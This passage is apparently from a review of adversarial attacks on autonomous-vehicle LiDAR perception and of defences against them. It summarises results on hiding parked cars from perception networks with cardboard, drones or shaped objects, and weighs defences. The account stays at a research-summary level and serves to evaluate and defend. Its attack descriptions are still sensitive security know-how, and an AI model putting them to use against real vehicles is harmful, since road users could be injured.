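A parked car whose points carry the label "ground" causes a crash only if every later stage of the driving software fails to correct the mistake. Zhu and colleagues measured only the labels in their road tests. On recorded scans, they also attacked two complete object detectors, which missed most of the vehicles. Tracking, other sensors and the planner could still correct the error, but the evidence on those stages comes mostly from other kinds of attack.

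### From points to boxes

In Apollo 3.0, a car that the network labels as background gets no bounding box, and no later step in the LiDAR pipeline recovers it. Apollo's filter for small groups of points could help the attacker by discarding the few points still labelled "vehicle".

Wrong labels would not affect software that groups points without using labels at this stage. The small Autoware vehicle that Sato and colleagues attacked with a laser worked this way, stopping for anything that stuck up from the road.

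When an attack changes the labels on the road surface, the wrong labels feed directly into the car's estimate of where it can drive, with no bounding boxes in between. A detailed map could override them if the area has one and the road hasn't changed since it was made.

Zhu and colleagues trained two detectors, Frustum-PointNet and Apollo's network, on KITTI and used the black-box attack to place five clusters in each of ten scenes. Frustum-PointNet missed 87% of the vehicles and Apollo missed 77%. They don't report how many vehicles the scenes contained, or how many the detectors missed without the attack, so the gap between 87% and 77% means little. The Apollo result still indicates that added clusters can hide vehicles from networks built quite differently from PointNet, since Apollo's network is convolutional and doesn't take one maximum over a large block of points.

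### Hiding cars from detectors with arbitrary objects

The same group's other 2021 study gives much better evidence on detectors. Zhu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of positions near a car at which any small object would hide it. Their search uses only the confidence of the boxes that overlap the car. It tries many random sets of positions, ranks the positions by how far they lower that confidence, and keeps the top few. Detectors normally report a confidence with each box, so this access is more realistic than access to a score for every point. The attack also seems to need far less computing time than the segmentation attack, taking about a minute and a half per scan for an 80% success rate.

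The table gives the results on KITTI, with four points in each cluster.

| Detector | Scans | Cars hidden | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 200 | 93% | 5.3 |
| Frustum-PointNet | 100 | 89% | 3.0 |
| PointPillars | 100 | 74% | 6.0 |
| VoxelNet | 100 | 71% | 5.6 |

Frustum-PointNet takes its maximum over the whole wedge of points around the car, and the attack needed about half as many clusters against it as against the other models. PointPillars takes its maximum over narrow columns, and the attack still hid three in four cars from it. The clusters were all close to the car, however, so this doesn't show that an object several metres away could affect PointPillars.

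The physical test used two hovering drones as the objects, each returning three to five points. The researchers drove towards a car, from 30 metres away to 5 metres away, from three directions and in two places. PIXOR missed the car in 88.5% of 801 frames. The miss rate was 97% to 100% at 25 to 30 metres and 79% to 83% at 5 to 10 metres. PointNet's labels had recovered more at close range, where they missed the parked car completely in only 52% of frames.

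However, a vehicle counted as hidden from the segmentation model only if the model relabelled every one of its points, whereas it counted as hidden from PIXOR as soon as the detector's confidence fell below 0.7. PIXOR may still have drawn a box around some of the hidden cars with a confidence of, say, 0.65, which a later stage could still use if the software passed it on.

In the one example that Zhu and colleagues show for PIXOR, a passing car made almost no difference, although it cut the attack's success rate against PointNet to 72.3%. They explain that PIXOR relies mainly on the points around the target's edges, which a passing car doesn't change.

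### Tracking over time

A tracker links detections from successive scans and can keep tracking a car for a moment after the detector loses it. In the road test of the segmentation attack, the sedan started only 20 metres from the parked car, although its LiDAR had a range of 120 metres. A self-driving car might have detected the parked car before the cardboard had any effect. The attack worked best between 20 and 10 metres, a distance the self-driving car would cover in 0.9 seconds at 40 kilometres per hour. A tracker that kept tracking a stationary car for one second after its last detection would not lose it in that time. But the drones were most effective at the longest distance tested, and if the attack also works at 40 or 50 metres, the tracker may have no earlier detection to use.

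Some detectors combine several scans themselves. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on driving sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset with two simulated laser attacks. One adds the points of a car that doesn't exist, and the other removes most of the points in the direction of a real car. The table shows results for four of the detectors. The fake-car results come from the hardest setting for that attack, and the missed-car results come from tests that removed about 90% of the points in a 60-degree sector.

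| Detector | Input | Fake cars detected | Real cars missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | One scan | 32% | 77% |
| CenterPoint-4f | Four scans | 45% | 59% |
| PTT | 32 scans | 50% | 50% |
| LoGoNet | One scan and camera images | 37% | 68% |

(The last column counts every target without a closely matching box, including any that the detector would have missed anyway.)

In these settings, detectors given more scans missed fewer real cars but accepted more fake ones. Their advantage against removal nearly vanished when the attack removed every point in a 20-degree sector, which made all four detectors miss 94% to 100% of the targets. Across all nine detectors, those that resisted one attack best tended to resist the other worst. The researchers suspect a common training technique that gives the detector more examples by pasting copies of cars into other scenes, much as a laser attack adds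 a fake car to a scan.

The older scans also had little influence in the experiments. CenterPoint-4f, which uses four scans, missed the car about 47% of the time when the laser removed points from only the newest scan, and about 90% of the time when it removed points from all four. When the newest scan was clean but the other three were still corrupted, the rate fell to about 15%. The detector would therefore probably find a parked car as soon as it reappeared in one frame. But clean older scans give limited protection against an attack on the current frame.

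Zhang and colleagues also tried a memory module that compares each scan with the expected positions of objects before the detector runs. It lowered the removal attack's success rate in all six settings, by at most 5 percentage points, but raised the fake-car attack's success rate in five of the six. They didn't test clusters beside a car, which remove almost no points and don't resemble a car. The module might detect that a car has suddenly lost its points, but a car hidden by clusters still has them.

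### Cameras and radar

Cardboard at the roadside hardly changes the camera image, so a camera could still detect the parked car. This helps if the system accepts an obstacle reported by either sensor alone, but if the LiDAR has to confirm the detection, the system can still miss the car.

Frustum-PointNet is an example of the second design, since it starts from the camera image but needs the LiDAR points to build its box. In the KITTI tests, it missed 87% of the vehicles even though the images were unaltered. Results for other fusion models are similar. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) hid a car from a fusion model by adding a limited number of points to the LiDAR scan, without changing the camera data. In *ATLAS*, LoGoNet did somewhat better than CenterPoint against removal and slightly worse against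 fake cars.

An attacker can also fool a car's camera and LiDAR with one object. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, changed the shape of ordinary items, such as a traffic cone, until neither sensor's network detected them. Shape affects both the camera image and the laser points, whereas paint and stickers mostly affect only the image. The attack is white-box and uses gradients computed through simulated versions of both sensors. It succeeded more than 91% of the time on recorded scenes, across three kinds of object and the fusion software of Apollo and Autoware.

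The physical evidence is more limited. On a real road, Apollo's LiDAR network detected an ordinary 75-centimetre box in 84 of 99 frames and a printed version in 1 of 108. The team then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested the two sensors together on a model road at about one-seventh scale. The system detected an ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions and a printed one at 2.

These objects hide themselves rather than something else, as the cardboard does. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes a closer match, a type of reflecting object that can hide a nearby vehicle from LiDAR, camera and radar together. So adding radar doesn't rule out this kind of attack either, although an attacker who has to fool three sensors at once has a much harder design problem than one who needs only cardboard.

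Zhu and colleagues propose sensor fusion as a defence but didn't test it against their segmentation attack. They caution that extra sensors cost money and that an attacker could target all of them. The cost argument is weak for robotaxis, which already carry cameras and radar.

### From a missed object to a collision

The planner uses the list of obstacles, the map and the drivable area to choose a path and a speed. It can't avoid an obstacle that is missing from all three. The car might still slow down for another reason, such as the added objects, if the software treats them as obstacles and they are close enough to the lane.

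The best whole-system evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who ran Apollo 5.0 in a simulator on a single-lane road at 30 kilometres per hour. The car hit the altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and stopped in all 100 runs with a normal cone. In the logs, both the camera and LiDAR networks missed the altered cone in every frame, so fusion had no detections of it to combine. The runs differed only slightly, so they effectively test one scene. But they show that Apollo had no other mechanism to prevent the crash, at least with the simulator's default sensors.

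A separate emergency braking system might have helped. Cao and colleagues doubt it, citing a study in which such systems in popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes. But a system that prevents the other 40% would still greatly reduce the attack's success.

Newer tools could fill the gap for the segmentation attack but haven't yet. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) connects a driving simulator, a traffic simulator and a model of radio messages between vehicles, and can pass its data to driving software. In the published test, the team drove a simulated car through a town for five minutes and used gradients to attack its detector, SECOND. With 300 points added to each scan, the detector kept 78% of its normal accuracy. The paper doesn't report whether the attack caused braking or collisions,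 so the result is evidence about detectors rather than whole vehicles.

### How researchers tested the defences

None of the studies below tested a defence on a road with physical objects. The next best test uses simulated clusters or simulated scans of an object. A good test also lets the attacker adapt, because a defence that stops an old attack may fail once the attacker takes it into account.

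| Defence | Test with added objects | Attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier removal | No | No |
| Purification of range images | No, only small shifts | No |
| Smoothing of sensor data | Simulated printed cone | No |
| Retraining a detector on clusters or sensitive positions | Simulated clusters | Yes, by searching again |
| Defense-PointNet | No, only shifted points | No |
| Majority voting | No | No |
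| Occlusion checks | No, only laser points | Yes |
| Memory of earlier scans | No, only simulated laser attacks | No |
| Camera and LiDAR fusion | Printed objects, simulated and real | Yes |

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a review of attacks on perception, lists a 2024 conference paper on an online defence against object-based LiDAR attacks.

### Cleaning the scan

Outlier removal deletes points that are unusually far from their neighbours. A common version computes each point's average distance dᵢ to its k nearest neighbours and deletes the point if

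dᵢ > μ + c · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole scan, and c is a setting. If k is 5, a cluster of 10 points within 0.3 metres would probably survive, because every point has five neighbours at most 0.3 metres away. If k is 20, at least eleven of the neighbours lie outside the cluster, and the points may stand out. But so may the points on a distant signpost or pedestrian, which the car needs to detect. The filter would also have to run before the network. Apollo's rule about small groups comes too late, since by then the added points have already affected the labels. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a filter of this kind on their attack.

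Cao and colleagues tested four ways of simplifying the sensor data to disrupt the attack that uses their printed cone. The best was median smoothing, which replaces each value with the median of the surrounding values and lowered the attack's success rate to 66% without making normal cones harder to detect. The attack depends on the cone's fine shape, which makes it a good target for smoothing. The cardboard attack works with many shapes, so small changes to the cardboard's points would probably have less effect.

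Purification tries to reconstruct the scan as it was before the attack. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, treat the attacked range image Yₙ as a noisy picture and look for a cleaner one, Yᵣ, that minimises

½‖Yₙ − Yᵣ‖² + λ · R(Yᵣ) + μ‖∇ₕYᵣ‖²

The first term keeps the result close to the input. R is a penalty learned from data, and the last term discourages sharp jumps between horizontal neighbours. (Here μ is a weight, not the mean in the outlier filter.) A small network with 50,000 parameters imitates five rounds of this optimisation. LENet, the segmentation network it protects, has 4 million parameters.

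The table shows IoU on SemanticPOSS under a medium-strength attack. The last row shows a network retrained on attacked scans.

| Setting | All classes | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 52.7% | 78.7% |
| Attack | 36.5% | 41.7% |
| Attack, with purification | 46.0% | 54.7% |
| Attack, with retraining | 43.1% | 67.1% |

Purification did better on average, but retraining protected car labels much better, which matters more against attacks that hide vehicles. Gkillas and colleagues write that purification recovers over 60% of the lost accuracy at every attack strength. In their results, it recovered 69% to 74% on SemanticKITTI but only 57% to 59% on SemanticPOSS. They also ran the method on a demonstration vehicle with a 16-beam LiDAR, where it raised IoU under a mild attack from 36.1% to 43.7%. That attack was still digital, and IoU was measured against the network's own output on clean scans.

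The purification method probably wouldn't remove a piece of cardboard. The attack in these tests shifts the distances in the image by small amounts, which leaves something like noise. In a range image 1,024 pixels wide, a 30-centimetre board 10 metres away covers about five neighbouring pixels, all at nearly the same distance, as a real object would. A purifier that erased the board would probably erase parts of real signs and pedestrians too.

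### Retraining the network

Retraining is the only defence here that anyone has tested against clusters of points representing arbitrary objects, and those tests used PIXOR, not PointNet. In the simpler of two versions, Zhu and colleagues added ten random clusters around one car in each training scan. The attack still hid 75% of the cars when they repeated it on the retrained detector.

The other version uses the finding that most of PIXOR's weak spots lie around a car's edges. During training, the researchers inserted points at ten random places along each car's edge and rewarded the detector for staying confident. The attack's success rate then fell to 34%. Without the defence, the detector had missed 77% to 93% of cars, depending on how many positions the search tried at a time. But a wider search raised the success rate to 59%, so the defence worked partly by forcing the attacker to search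 more. Using more edge positions in training also risked making the detector less accurate on normal scans.

PointNet would need a different version of this defence, because a point anywhere in the block can change the network's global feature. Training would have to cover clusters across the whole block as well as along the car's edges. This seems feasible, since the software can generate random clusters with little computation, but Zhu and colleagues didn't try it on their segmentation models.

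*Defense-PointNet* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) targets the global feature, but only for classifying single objects. It splits the network into a first part that computes the 1,024 numbers of the global feature and a second part that chooses a class. During training, a third network, the discriminator, predicts from the global feature whether the object was attacked. The first part is trained to make those predictions wrong, so attacked and clean objects should end up with similar features.

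| Training | Accuracy on clean objects | Accuracy on attacked objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.6% | 86.6% |
| With attacked objects | 93.0% | 94.9% |
| Defense-PointNet | 94.1% | 96.4% |

The attack takes a single gradient step that shifts existing points, and even the undefended network resisted it fairly well. Oddly, both defended networks did better on attacked objects than on clean ones. The attack computes its step from the correct class, so the networks may have learned to identify the class from the shift itself. If so, the figures overstate the networks' robustness, and a stronger attack with many steps would show this.

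The idea might also work for street scenes. A segmentation network could learn to produce the same global feature with and without a few clusters, which would address the cause of the problem. But the network would then also have to ignore small real objects, or at least recognise them only from their own points.

When Cao and colleagues added attacked examples to the camera network's training data, the success rate of their fusion attack fell to 69%. A form of adversarial training that creates new attacks as the network learns lowered it only to 95%, probably because those attacks were too weak. Chen and colleagues had more success retraining detectors against LiDAttack, so the benefit of retraining varies a lot with the attack and the network.

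### Majority voting

Zhu and colleagues suggest training several segmentation models with different starting weights and variations of the data, then giving each point the label that most of them predict. This defence relies on attacks transferring poorly between the models, but attacks transfer least between different kinds of network, and these models would all be the same kind.

For a rough estimate, suppose the attack always fools the model it was computed on and fools each of the others independently with probability q. With three models, the majority vote is wrong if at least one of the other two is fooled, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)². The table uses three values of q from attacks on classifiers and detectors because comparable figures for segmentation with added clusters are lacking.

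| Source of q | q | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet to PointNet++, three clusters | 8.9% | 17% | 4% |
| PointNet to another PointNet, three clusters | 48.3% | 73% | 66% |
| PIXOR to another PIXOR, rooftop object | 73.5% | 93% | 94% |

Voting could therefore help a lot if the models have different designs, but may help only a little if they are copies of one design. When q is high, the independence assumption overstates the attacker's success, because the same easy scenes probably fool several models at once. However, the calculation also assumes that the attacker has access to only one model. An attacker who could query the whole group could search for positions that fool most of the models. Voting also requires considerable computation, because the car would have to run every model on every scan.

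### Checking what blocks the laser

Sun and colleagues designed two defences against fake cars created with a laser, both based on the fact that a real car blocks the beams that hit it. CARLO checks each detected box and rejects the car as fake if many beams pass through the box and hit something behind it, or if much of the space inside is empty. On average, this cut the success rate of their laser attack to 5.5%. SVF builds the same idea into the network. It first segments a front view of the scan, in which an object and whatever it hides lie side by side, and then passes each point's score to the detector. With SVF, the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time. Both defences also remained effective in tests where the attacker optimised against them.

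Neither is likely to stop the attack on PointNet. CARLO checks the boxes that a detector has drawn, and a hidden car has no box. Even if the detector drew a box around the cardboard, it would pass the check, because the cardboard is a real object that blocks the laser as it should. SVF depends on a segmentation network, which is the kind of model Zhu and colleagues attack. Their clusters changed the labels of 77% of the target points on SqueezeSeg, another network that works on a front view, but they didn't test the attack on SVF itself.

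The same physics might be more useful for finding real objects that the network has mislabelled. A parked car labelled as ground still blocks the laser and leaves a gap in the scan behind it, and many of its points are a metre or more above the road. Software could look for gaps with no detected object in front of them, or for "ground" points that are too high to be ground. These checks need no neural network, and a few pieces of cardboard could not change the geometry they rely on. Slopes, kerbs and dark surfaces that return no echo would cause false alarms, so the checks' value would depend on how often the car braked unnecessarily.
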